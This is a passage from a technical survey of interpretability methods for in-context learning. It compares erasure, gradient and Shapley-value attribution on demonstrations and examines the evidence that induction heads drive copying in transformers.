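To score a whole demonstration, Ye and colleagues add up the gradient scores of its tokens, or erase all its tokens together. For every method except integrated gradients, they also replace q(y | X) with the probability of the right answer minus that of a specific wrong one. If the right answer is "Kätzchen" and the wrong one is "Katze", a demonstration would then not score higher merely for making German nouns more likely.

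### Shapley values for two demonstrations

Erasure removes one demonstration while all the others stay. Lloyd Shapley's formula from 1953, which he devised to divide a group's winnings among its members, takes every possible subset into account. Let v(S) be the score of the answer when only the demonstrations in S are present. With n demonstrations, the Shapley value of demonstration i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

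where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i. The result is the average change in v when demonstration i joins, over all the orders in which one could add the demonstrations. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, list the principles behind it. The values add up to the total gain, equal contributors get equal values, and a demonstration that never changes the score gets zero. SHAP applies the formula to the inputs of any model. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SHAP and LIME, which fits a sparse linear model instead, as widely used.

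With two demonstrations the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

For the prompt "dog → Hund, cat → Katze, dog →", let v(S) be 1 if the model would answer "Hund" when shown only the demonstrations in S, and 0 otherwise. An exact copier answers correctly whenever the first demonstration is present, so v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(1,2) = 1. With v(∅) = 0, the Shapley values of the two demonstrations are 1 and 0. A fuzzy matcher gets the same scores because an identical item is also the most similar one, so no calculation on this prompt can distinguish the two.

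Changing the query to "puppy" does separate the two models. The exact copier finds no match, so "Hund" scores 0 on every subset. The fuzzy matcher still outputs "Hund", and its attribution still gives all the credit to the first demonstration. But the different answers to the new query already distinguish the models, so the attribution adds little.

Other models get the same Shapley values even though they use the demonstrations differently. The table adds three for which both values are ½. The last column is the interaction, which measures what the demonstrations contribute jointly beyond their separate contributions:

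I = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

| How the model uses the demonstrations | v(1), v(2), v(1,2) | Erasure | Shapley | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from the first | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Needs both | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Averages them | ½, ½, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |
| Needs either one | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |

This is because the Shapley value splits the interaction I equally between the two demonstrations. When v(∅) = 0, this gives φ₁ = v(1) + I/2. If v(1,2) is also 1, then φ₁ = ½ [1 + v(1) − v(2)], so the Shapley values depend only on the difference between v(1) and v(2), and we can't tell from them whether the model would still give its answer with only one of the demonstrations.

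Erasure does distinguish the last three rows, but when either demonstration is enough, it gives both a score of zero. Removing one changes nothing, even though the model would fail if both were removed. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for finding the influential texts in a long context, relies on Shapley values being positive both when the model needs every text and when any one of them is enough. Shapley values are better here for finding which texts mattered at all, while erasure or the interaction shows more about how the model combined them.

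Gradient methods disagree in the same way. Let x₁ and x₂ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), so that the last three models can be written as x₁x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂. At the full prompt, where x₁ and x₂ are both 1, input times gradient gives (1, 1), (½, ½) and (0, 0), the same as erasure. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give (½, ½) for all three, the same as Shapley. This example is simpler than a real prompt, but it shows that the methods can disagree even when each works as intended.

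An interaction of 1 does not show that a model inferred a rule, either. In Yang and colleagues' made-up language, a model needs two lines of the prompt to produce wug-or-nak, so the interaction is 1 whether the model applies a rule or copies the two endings separately. An interaction of 1 does rule out copying from a single line.

### Tasks with one decisive example

To test attribution methods, researchers need prompts where they already know which demonstration matters. Ye and colleagues constructed five tasks in which nearly all the demonstrations fit two rules and only one shows which rule is correct. For example, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters". The demonstration "vvv → vvvvv" shows that the rule is "add two letters", so the answer for "i" is "iii", not "ii".

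| Task | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | Take the token at a fixed position | Take the token that differs from the others |
| Add-or-Multiply | Add a fixed number of tokens | Multiply the number of tokens |
| Verb-Object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city |
| Tense-Article | True if the verb ends in -ing | True if the first word is "The" |
| Pos-Title | True if there is an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case |

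A sixth task, associative recall, requires only exact copying. The prompt lists keys with their values, and the query repeats one of the keys. Each task had 360 questions, with 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations per prompt. The two rules were correct equally often, and the decisive example could appear in any position except the first.

The six models were Llama-2-7B and 13B, Gemma-2-2B, 9B and 27B, and Mistral-7B. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned them on the tasks and scored attributions only for questions the model answered correctly, because if a model did not use the decisive example, the methods would have no influence from it to detect. The models showed similar patterns without fine-tuning, but scores were low on the last three tasks in the table.

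A method passed the stricter test if it gave the decisive example the highest score, and the looser test if it ranked that example in the top two. The looser test is reasonable because the decisive example reveals the rule only when compared with another example. With ten examples, random guessing would pass the stricter test 10% of the time and the looser test 20% of the time.

Erasure did best overall, which is unsurprising because the tasks become ambiguous without the decisive example. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours erasure. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best and integrated gradients worst. Choosing the demonstration with the most similar spelling was a fairly strong baseline, though the gradient norm often beat it. Attention weights generally did badly. No method did well on Verb-Object, Tense-Article or Pos-Title, and some frequently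 failed even on associative recall, where they only had to find the line from which the model copied a value, so their scores on harder tasks are hard to trust.

Gradient methods tended to do worse in larger models. Asking the model which example was most helpful worked better as models grew, mainly on Linear-or-Distinct and associative recall. When the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 100 in Gemma-2-2B, gradient methods held steady or improved, even though a random guess became less likely to be right, while the model's own reports got worse. Those reports are also a different kind of evidence, because the question already contained the right answer and asked which example helps to determine it. A capable model could reply correctly by solving the puzzle again, without knowing how it had reached the answer the first time.

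### How a default rule defeats erasure

Erasure should find the decisive example almost every time if the tasks are ambiguous without it. To find out why it did not, Ye and colleagues removed the example and checked which rule Gemma-2-2B followed.

| Task | Correct without the example, rule A applies | Correct without the example, rule B applies | Erasure ranks the example first |
|---|---|---|---|
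| Linear-or-Distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Tense-Article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Pos-Title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |
| Add-or-Multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |

On Linear-or-Distinct, the model nearly always chose the token by position when the demonstrations fit both rules. When that default was the right rule, removing the decisive example hardly changed the answer, so the example's erasure score was close to zero. When the default was wrong, removing the example changed the answer, so erasure could find it. Each case makes up half the questions, so with ten demonstrations, a method that always succeeds in one case and guesses at random in the other would rank the decisive example first 55% of the time, close to the results in the first two rows.

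The default explains Pos-Title and Add-or-Multiply less well. The model's preference for one rule was about equally weak in both, yet erasure identified the example on 92% of prompts in one and 51% in the other. The difference may come from how confident the model is without the example. If it is unsure on every prompt, removing the example lowers the probability of the right answer even when that answer still ranks first. If it confidently picks one rule on some prompts and the other rule on others, the probability drops only when the pick is wrong.

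Ye and colleagues left SHAP and LIME for future work, but a simplified calculation gives some idea of how Shapley values would have done. Suppose there are ten demonstrations and the model answers correctly only if it has the decisive example and at least one other. If the demonstrations are added in random order, adding the decisive one makes the answer correct unless it comes first, so its Shapley value is 0.9, and the other nine share the remaining 0.1. Now suppose that the default rule happens to be right and any single demonstration is enough to trigger it. All ten then get 0.1. On this reasoning, Shapley values would find the decisive example in the same cases as erasure. When both miss it, erasure would give every demonstration zero, while Shapley values would divide the credit equally.

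It is also debatable whether erasure fails in these cases. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a model's statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it. When the default is right, the decisive example supports the answer but may not have caused it. If it didn't, a score near zero is a correct contributive attribution, and it counts as an error only under the benchmark's assumption that a model answering correctly must have used the example. That assumption is more reasonable when the default is wrong, because the model could hardly have reached the right answer without the example.

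### Do integrated gradients work on demonstrations?

The poor results for integrated gradients are surprising because many researchers prefer the method to plain gradients on theoretical grounds. One possible reason is that the method follows a straight line from the baseline to the prompt. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, pointed out that vectors partway along the line don't correspond to real text, so gradients there may be weak evidence of how the model treats it. They proposed paths that stay close to actual words, and these worked better on sentiment classification.

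Ye and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients has a further problem with demonstrations. The line from zero to the word "excellent" might pass near "okay" and "good", which form a meaningful scale. But halving every vector in a prompt may change the task, so the gradients along the line would mix a demonstration's importance for this task with its importance for others. When they used padding tokens instead of zeros as the baseline in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy fell. The comparison with the other methods is slightly uneven, though, because only integrated gradients was used to explain the right answer by itself, while the others were used to explain its advantage over the wrong one.

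*DETAIL* (2024) reports similarly weak results on ordinary classification. The experimenters replaced the labels of 20 demonstrations with arbitrary letters, then discarded the ten that each method rated least useful. If the ratings are accurate, a model should do better with the remaining ten than after random deletion. For Vicuna-7B on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective, accuracy was 65.8% with integrated gradients, 66.5% with LIME and 65.4% with random deletion. On three other datasets, both methods were also within about three points of random deletion, and usually below it.

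By contrast, Datta, Wang and colleagues report in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* that the scores reliably capture the influence of individual examples on a model's predictions. They also found that later examples generally score higher, which agrees with results from methods that do not use gradients.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the tests use different standards. If a model gives extra weight to recent examples, faithful attributions, meaning ones that reflect what the model did, should favour recent examples too. They would still often miss a decisive example near the start of the prompt, and they would be a poor guide to which demonstrations to keep for other queries. But Ye and colleagues found that gradient norm identified the decisive example more often in the same models, so integrated gradients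 missed at least some information that was available. For now, it seems unwise to rely on integrated gradients alone to decide which demonstration a model used.

*DETAIL* offers its own method as an alternative, and it shows how an attribution can build in a theory of in-context learning. The method assumes that the model behaves as if it fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to the demonstrations. As inputs to this regression it uses the model's internal vectors just before each label, taken from a middle layer. It then asks how giving demonstration z more weight would change the regression's loss L on the query:

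influence(z, query) = ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the regression's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The language model's weights never change. Keeping the ten highest-scoring demonstrations gave 74.7% on Subj, about nine points above random deletion. The calculation took 5 seconds, compared with 593 seconds for integrated gradients.

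This is good evidence that the scores pick out useful demonstrations, but not that the model runs a regression. Vectors from the middle of the model could also help identify useful demonstrations if the model worked in many other ways, including fuzzy matching. The scores also carried over to another model. Demonstrations that *DETAIL* selected with Vicuna-7B raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 by an average of 17.9 points over random selection. This suggests that the scores partly measure the quality of a demonstration, such as whether its label is right, and not only how one model used it.

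The same work shows the redundancy problem in practice. With 20 demonstrations, four of which had wrong labels, the method found the wrong ones much faster than chance, while removing one demonstration at a time did about as badly as random selection. A single demonstration among 20 may have too little effect on its own for erasure to detect.

### Shapley values at a reasonable cost

Calculating exact Shapley values for ten demonstrations requires running the model on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, while erasure requires 11 runs. With 100 demonstrations, there are about 10³⁰ subsets. Researchers therefore sample subsets, limit which ones they consider, or replace the language model with a simpler one, and each shortcut changes what the scores mean.

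*DemoShapley* (2024) applies sampled Shapley values to demonstrations. It starts from the model's accuracy with no demonstrations, adds candidates one at a time in random order, and credits each with the resulting change in accuracy on a development set. This measures how useful a demonstration is across many queries, but it does not explain individual answers, because a demonstration that is useful on average may have played no part in a given answer. The accuracy changes also do not show whether the model copied the demonstration's label or learned something from it about the task.

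Language models usually pick their outputs at random from a distribution, which adds to the noise from sampling subsets. Naudot and colleagues show that if the model answers each subset afresh, the Shapley values may no longer add up to the total. Storing one answer per subset and reusing it restores this property and reduces computation, but makes the model look more consistent than it is. They illustrate this with GPT-4.1-mini, which had to name the likely disease from lists of four to ten symptoms. When they varied the symptoms only within a sliding window of three, computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms, and the scores stayed closer to the full Shapley values than erasure scores did. Applying Shapley values to demonstrations is harder because the formula treats v as a function of a set, while in-context learning depends on order, and removing a demonstration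 also brings its neighbours together.

ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, covers contexts with many more parts. It deletes random groups of sentences, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear model that predicts this probability (on a logit scale) from which sentences are present. The linear model's weights are the attribution scores. A penalty pushes most of them to zero, on the grounds that a few sentences usually account for a response. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, and two sentences were responsible for most of the answer.

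A linear model has no interaction term, so its weights cannot distinguish a language model that needs both demonstrations from one that averages them. Fitting it to plain probabilities for the four subsets in the two-demonstration example gives each demonstration a weight of ½ in both cases. The fit would be worse, though, for the language model that needs both. In the Antarctica example, the effect of deleting both sentences was close to the sum of their separate effects, and the linear predictions were accurate. Large errors would suggest that the language model does not simply add the effects of its sources, so the errors are worth reporting alongside the scores.

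Interaction methods estimate the missing terms. For two demonstrations this takes four runs, but the number of combinations grows so fast that one earlier framework could not go beyond about 20 features, according to *ProxySPEX*. The SPEX algorithm scales to about 1,000 by relying on the tendency for only a few interactions to matter. It uses a kind of Fourier transform to rewrite v as a sum of simple patterns over subsets, and looks for the few with large coefficients. *SPEX* (2025) shows that these coefficients yield Shapley values and several interaction scores. Unlike scores for single demonstrations, interaction scores could show that a model relied on a particular pair, such as the decisive example and one of the ambiguous ones.

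*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour lookup. It stores each context token with a vector for the text before it. To explain a response token, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding text is most similar and checks whether they match the response token. Computing Shapley values for this lookup takes only about N² steps for N tokens. On 500 prompts in which the model had to recall the value for a given key, the method identified the source every time. ContextCite did too with 64 random deletions, but its accuracy was only 81% to 83% with eight. On QuoteSum, where annotators had marked which passage each short answer came from, TokenShapley was right for 92.5% of the examples with Llama-3.

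These results make it a good tool for finding quotations and copied facts. But it cannot provide evidence that a model copies, because it assumes copying. A context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the response token. If a model translates "kitten" as "Kätzchen", which is not in the prompt, no demonstration can get a positive score, even if the model needed all of them to infer that it should translate into German.

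### Which kind of explanation is enough

Many people want an explanation of a model's output but not its mechanism. Someone whose model misclassified a customer complaint may only need to know which mislabelled example was responsible, so they can remove it. Ye and colleagues defend input attribution by arguing that some users only need to know which part of the context the model relied on. ContextCite is useful in the same way when a model misreads a source. Its contributive attribution can point to the passage the model misread, while a citation method that looks for support would find nothing that backs the false statement.

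Attribution by deletion also works on models whose weights are private. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a newsletter essay, treats a language model as an ordinary classifier that chooses the next token, so standard Shapley tools apply without any knowledge of its architecture. Users can group tokens into sentences or whole demonstrations, and can replace a part with an alternative instead of deleting it. According to the essay, a Shapley explanation takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model, and a six-token answer requires a separate set of scores for each token. Token probabilities are unavailable for some commercial models, such as GPT-5 and Claude, so a user can only see whether the most likely token changes. Gradients take less computation but require access to the weights and much more memory. *ICE* (2026), an evaluation of explanation methods, left out integrated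 gradients for models of 7 billion parameters and above because of the memory they require.

The essay also argues that research on internal mechanisms has not delivered, "especially not for users" of language models. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue this at greater length in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They think an explanation short enough for people to grasp will leave out the unusual cases that matter most for safety. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

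Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize input attribution. They list saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision, among the methods that disappointed. In a 2020 study, the maps barely changed when experimenters set some of the model's layers to random values, so they could not have reflected what those layers had learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons rather than returning to scoring inputs. Even if they are right about the record of mechanistic research, that does not make attribution more accurate.

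Users also can't tell a good attribution from a bad one by whether it looks reasonable. *ICE* reports zero correlation, across three models, between how faithful an attribution was and how well it matched the words people had picked as reasons. An attribution that highlights "cat → Katze" for the query "kitten" looks convincing because a person would make the same connection. Users can check it by removing or changing that demonstration and seeing whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this by deleting the highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the probability of a response drops.

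That check can establish that a demonstration mattered, which may be enough for someone cleaning up a prompt. It is not enough to predict what the model will do with a new query, because a model that copies and a model that infers the task may both depend on the same demonstration. The criticism of mechanistic research is weaker here because the proposed alternative does not make that prediction possible.

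Attribution is harder still when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ye and colleagues tested this with an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B on Add-or-Multiply, scoring the examples only for their influence on the final answer. Erasure ranked the decisive example first in 11.3% of cases, about as often as chance, and in the top two in 17.4%. It assigned 82% of its total score to the written reasoning, which makes sense for the last step because the model could read the answer off its own text. But the examples had their influence earlier, when the model wrote that text. Tracing it would require attributing the reasoning to the examples as well as the answer to the reasoning.

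## The copying circuit found in small models

In very small transformers, researchers can work out from the weights what each attention head does, without scoring any inputs. Elhage and colleagues did this for models with one or two layers of attention and no MLP blocks. In a two-layer model, they found a pair of heads that copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Much of the later work on copying in large models starts from this pair.

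### What one layer can copy

In a one-layer model, the behaviour of a head comes down to two large tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If W_E is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, the tables are

query-key circuit: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

output-value circuit: W_U W_O W_V W_E

The query-key circuit gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one. The output-value circuit gives the change in every token's logit when the head attends to a particular earlier token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a table of either circuit has about 2.5 billion entries, but the largest are often easy to interpret. One head might raise the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The effect of attending to "keep" doesn't depend on the current token, so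 the same head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this kind.

Most attention heads in the one-layer models copy. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and make the model more likely to predict them. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads did this to a significant degree. In a few cases, the copying looks almost like following a pattern. For example, tokenizers often treat "Ralph" as one token after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. A head can attend from "R" back to the whole name and predict "alph", but only because training has fixed the connection between those particular tokens.

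A one-layer model cannot do this for a new pattern. After A B C A, a head may make B more likely because B often follows A in general, and it would make C more likely for the same reason. It can't use the fact that B followed A in this prompt, because the vector at B's position has no information about the token before it.

### Two heads on a repeated sequence

A second layer solves the problem. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position before it and adds a version of that token to the residual stream as a tag. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query vector from the current token and compares it with the tags. The table shows this comparison for the last position of A B C A, with made-up scores of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise.

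| Position | Token | Tag | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 98% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.7% |

The head attends to position 2 because of its tag, A. It then copies the token at that position, B, and the output step raises B's logit. The key and value vectors therefore use different information from the same position. If the head matched on the token itself, it would attend to the first A and predict another A.

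The same steps can be written as a sum. Let t_j be a vector with a 1 for the token at position j and 0 for every other token, and let P stand for the previous-token head's W_O W_V W_E. If that head attends only to the previous position, the residual stream after the first layer contains

x_j = W_E t_j + P t_{j−1}

The induction head's score between the current position i and an earlier position j is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. Multiplying this out gives four terms, since each position contributes a token and a tag. The term that produces induction is

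(W_E t_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (P t_{j−1})

The circuit compares the current token with the token before position j. It works for any pair of tokens whose vectors the weights can match, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head through its key vectors. In Q-composition, the output enters through the query vector. Both change where the second head attends. In V-composition, the output enters through the value vectors and changes what the second head moves, so the two heads act like a single head that carries information over two steps. V-composition played little part in the small two-layer models.

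Models can also produce this behaviour without K-composition. Olsson and colleagues report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the second A back to the first and copies its position, 1, instead of the token. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one in its query vector, so it attends to position 2. This works only in models that add position information to the residual stream.

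Copying from demonstrations usually requires matching more than one token. In "dog → Hund, cat → Katze, cat →", the simple circuit would match on the arrow and split its attention between "Hund" and "Katze". To choose "Katze", the head must also compare the word before the last arrow with the word two positions before each candidate. Earlier heads must therefore move information to both the query side and the key side. Olsson and colleagues note that more sophisticated induction heads shift information on the query side as well.

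### Testing whether a head copies

A head's output-value table is too large to inspect entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues use its eigenvalues to test the whole table for copying. If a combination of tokens v is an eigenvector of the table M, then Mv = λv, and a positive λ means attending to those tokens raises the logits of the same tokens. The combination can be as narrow as the different spellings of one word or as broad as all plural words. Random tables have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive probably copies.

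The test is only reliable on average. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the table's diagonal, which contains each token's effect on its own logit. Individual tokens can still go the other way. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the table

| | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | −2 | −1 |

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the second token makes that token less likely.

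The eigenvalue test also doesn't settle what counts as a copy. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than the words themselves. This helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

### How the same circuit tolerates inexact matches

The current token and the tag don't have to be identical, since similar tokens can have similar vectors. Suppose that an identical token gets a match score of 5, a similar one 4 and an unrelated one 0. If the prompt offers one similar token and three unrelated ones, the similar token gets

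e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3) ≈ 95%

of the attention. If an identical token replaces one of the unrelated ones, the split between identical and similar is about 72% to 27%. One head, with the same weights, can therefore copy after an exact match when there is one and after a similar token when there isn't. A researcher who tested it only on repeated text would see exact copying, and one who tested it only on the kitten prompt would see fuzzy matching.

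The split depends on the size of the scores. If larger weights doubled them to 10, 8 and 0, it would become 88% to 12% in favor of the identical token. But a similar token with no better competitor would then get about 99.9% of the attention. Softmax only compares the candidates with each other, so scaling up the scores strengthens the preference for the best match even when that match is inexact.

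The output step can also be approximate. Elhage and colleagues found that attending to a token raises the probability of that token most, and of similar tokens to a lesser extent. A head that attends to "Katze" might therefore slightly raise the probability of "Kätzchen" because the words are similar, without any computation that identifies the task as translating "kitten".

Gonon and colleagues built a task in which only similarity can reveal the match. Their Gaussian Match-and-Copy benchmark replaces words with random vectors e₁ to e_T, all from the same normal distribution. It picks one position t₀ at random and makes a query that is correlated with the vector there:

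e = C e_{t₀} + ξ

C is a fixed matrix and ξ is noise. The model has to predict the vector after the match, multiplied by another fixed matrix, plus more noise. No earlier vector equals the query and none stands out on its own, so the model has to compare the query with all of them. It can't memorise which vector follows which, because every prompt has new vectors.

Standard transformers learned a previous-token head followed by an induction head. Gonon and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the context up to 1,024 vectors, in both GPT-2 and Llama 3 designs. Some settings failed to train, but every model that solved the task had high scores for both kinds of head. Sequence models without attention did substantially worse with similar resources. One trained transformer also adapted quickly to Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, when the experimenters froze its attention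 blocks and trained only new input and output layers. The new input layer may account for part of this result, as it may for the frozen GPT-2 that Bhattamishra and colleagues tested on bit strings.

Gonon and colleagues connect this to the size of the scores in a simplified attention model. Gradient descent, the usual training method, could reach many solutions. They prove that, under some technical conditions, when the training loss approaches zero, the weights keep growing while their direction settles on the one that separates the match from the other vectors by the widest margin. Attention then comes close to choosing a single position. The proof assumes that training succeeds, so it doesn't explain why training succeeds in real models.

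The benchmark is strong evidence that transformers can use the two-head circuit for fuzzy matching and readily learn to do so. It provides no evidence about how often language models rely on that circuit, because the task rewards nothing else. The right answer is also always something that follows the match, so inferring rules would not improve a model's score.

### The case for induction heads in larger models

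In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that attention heads of this kind, if they also match approximately, might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations. Their six lines of evidence vary a lot in strength.

Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLP blocks, disabling induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning score, which measures how much context improves a model's predictions. Disabling most other heads appeared to increase the score. A model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, context helps more, so the score rises even though the model has got worse. Olsson and colleagues did not run these ablations on their full-scale models, partly because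 the compute required grows faster than model size.

They also changed the architecture so that a head needs no earlier layer to learn about the previous token. Their "smeared key" models mix each key vector with the previous one:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own α, and σ keeps the share between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models gained the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. This is good evidence that one-layer models normally lack this ability because they lack information about the previous token. It is weaker evidence about large models, which have enough layers to do many other things.

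The third argument rested on the mechanism known from small models. A head that finds earlier matches and copies what followed must help prediction at least sometimes, and help more as the context offers more possible matches. The other three arguments were circumstantial. Induction heads appear at the same stage of training as most of the in-context learning score, some heads in a large model do more than literal copying, and measurements look similar in small and large models. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows.

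| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

This is a fair account, though "medium" may be too high for the last entry. Olsson and colleagues point out that heads in different layers can combine in many ways, and that large models have room for more of these combinations. If they all develop at the same time as induction heads, the timing can't show which of them matter.

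Another problem is their measure, the token-loss difference, which Şahin and colleagues later found largely reflects repetition. Once a model has induction heads, the difference is about 0.4 nats, whether the model has two layers or 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Because the score barely changes with model size, it probably misses much of what makes large models better at tasks with demonstrations.

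### Heads that translate and sort

The most suggestive examples come from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, in which Olsson and colleagues describe three heads that they classify as induction heads. One copies repeated text literally. Another matches words across English, French and German versions of the same passage. At each step, it attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, jumping back and forth where the word order differs.

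A head that finds the right foreign word has matched by meaning, but the evidence that it also produces the word in the new language is weaker. The head didn't always directly raise the logit of the right translation, although its overall contribution was positive. On repeated random text, it scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for the literal copying head. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further. If so, the head retrieves a meaning and other components turn it into a word, whereas in the two-layer circuit the induction head itself raises the answer's logit.

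The experimenters tested the third head on lines they had generated from four templates, each line ending in a number assigned to its template. At the end of a line such as "January bird", the head attended mainly to the number after "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal. It gave little attention to "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different template. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to numbers on earlier lines with the same template. With four equally common templates, spreading attention evenly over the earlier numbers would put roughly a quarter on those lines.

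Fuzzy matching is enough to explain this behavior, which Olsson and colleagues suggest could be seen as learning a simple function in context. If earlier layers have marked "January" as a month and "bird" as an animal, the earlier line that matches best is one with the same two marks, and the head can copy its number. The model needs no rule that connects months and animals with that number. The head would fail on a pattern whose number had not yet appeared, while a model that had learned how the numbers were assigned might succeed.

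### One name for a mechanism and a behaviour

The term "induction head" has two meanings. Elhage and colleagues use it for part of a mechanism in a two-layer model, in which a previous-token head supplies the tags and the induction head's weights match them. Olsson and colleagues define it by behaviour. They show a model a random sequence of tokens twice, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit. Using random tokens excludes heads that merely attend to plausible next words. They chose a behavioural definition because MLP blocks make the weights of large models much harder to analyse.

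Several mechanisms can pass the behavioural test, so a pass doesn't show which one a model uses. A head that matches tags passes, and so does one that uses GPT-2's arithmetic on positions. In the smeared-key models, a single layer can pass without any previous-token head. Some heads may match on one token and others on several, with help from many earlier components. When a paper reports induction heads in a model with billions of parameters, it has usually shown the behaviour, which doesn't mean that anyone has traced the circuit.

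The test also doesn't show what a head does on ordinary text. A repeated random sequence has no grammar, topic or meaning, so repetition is almost the only useful pattern in it. A head that normally does something more complicated may simply copy on such a sequence. For example, nobody could have predicted from the translation head's behaviour on random tokens that it would follow a sentence across three languages. The test would also miss any head that relies heavily on context in ordinary text but does nothing recognisable on random tokens.

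Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour. They argue separately that the same heads do more than copy and that, in small models, they match the known mechanism. For large models, they hypothesise that a similar mechanism works on more abstract features instead of exact tokens.

Defining induction heads by their behaviour is still useful for finding heads worth studying. But it doesn't follow that in-context learning is matching and copying tokens from the premises that induction heads drive in-context learning and that induction heads match and copy tokens. The first premise uses the behavioural definition, and the second uses the mechanistic one.

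### Disabling the strongest head

A high score on the behavioural test also doesn't mean that a model depends on the head. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) set the output of the highest-scoring induction head in each of eight small models to zero and measured how much the model's score on an artificial copying task dropped. For comparison, he disabled the whole MLP block in the same layer and, separately, 24 random heads. The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations the induction head's effect was above the average random head's.

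| Model | Induction score | Effect of disabling the head | Effect of disabling the MLP block | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.87 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
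| Pythia-160M | 0.98 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.97 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

A random head would have an induction score of about 0.01, and all eight models contain a head that scores clearly higher. Yet disabling that head had a larger effect than disabling random heads in only three of the models. In the other five, disabling the MLP block had the larger effect. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits play a causal part in copying, not that attention matters more than the MLP blocks.

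Redundancy probably explains much of this. The models' scores before ablation were between 11 and 18 in magnitude, so removing the strongest head reduced Pythia-70M's score by about an eighth, and every other model's by less. Most of the copying evidently continued without that head, most likely because other induction heads took over. Disabling all the induction heads together would better test whether the model needs induction.

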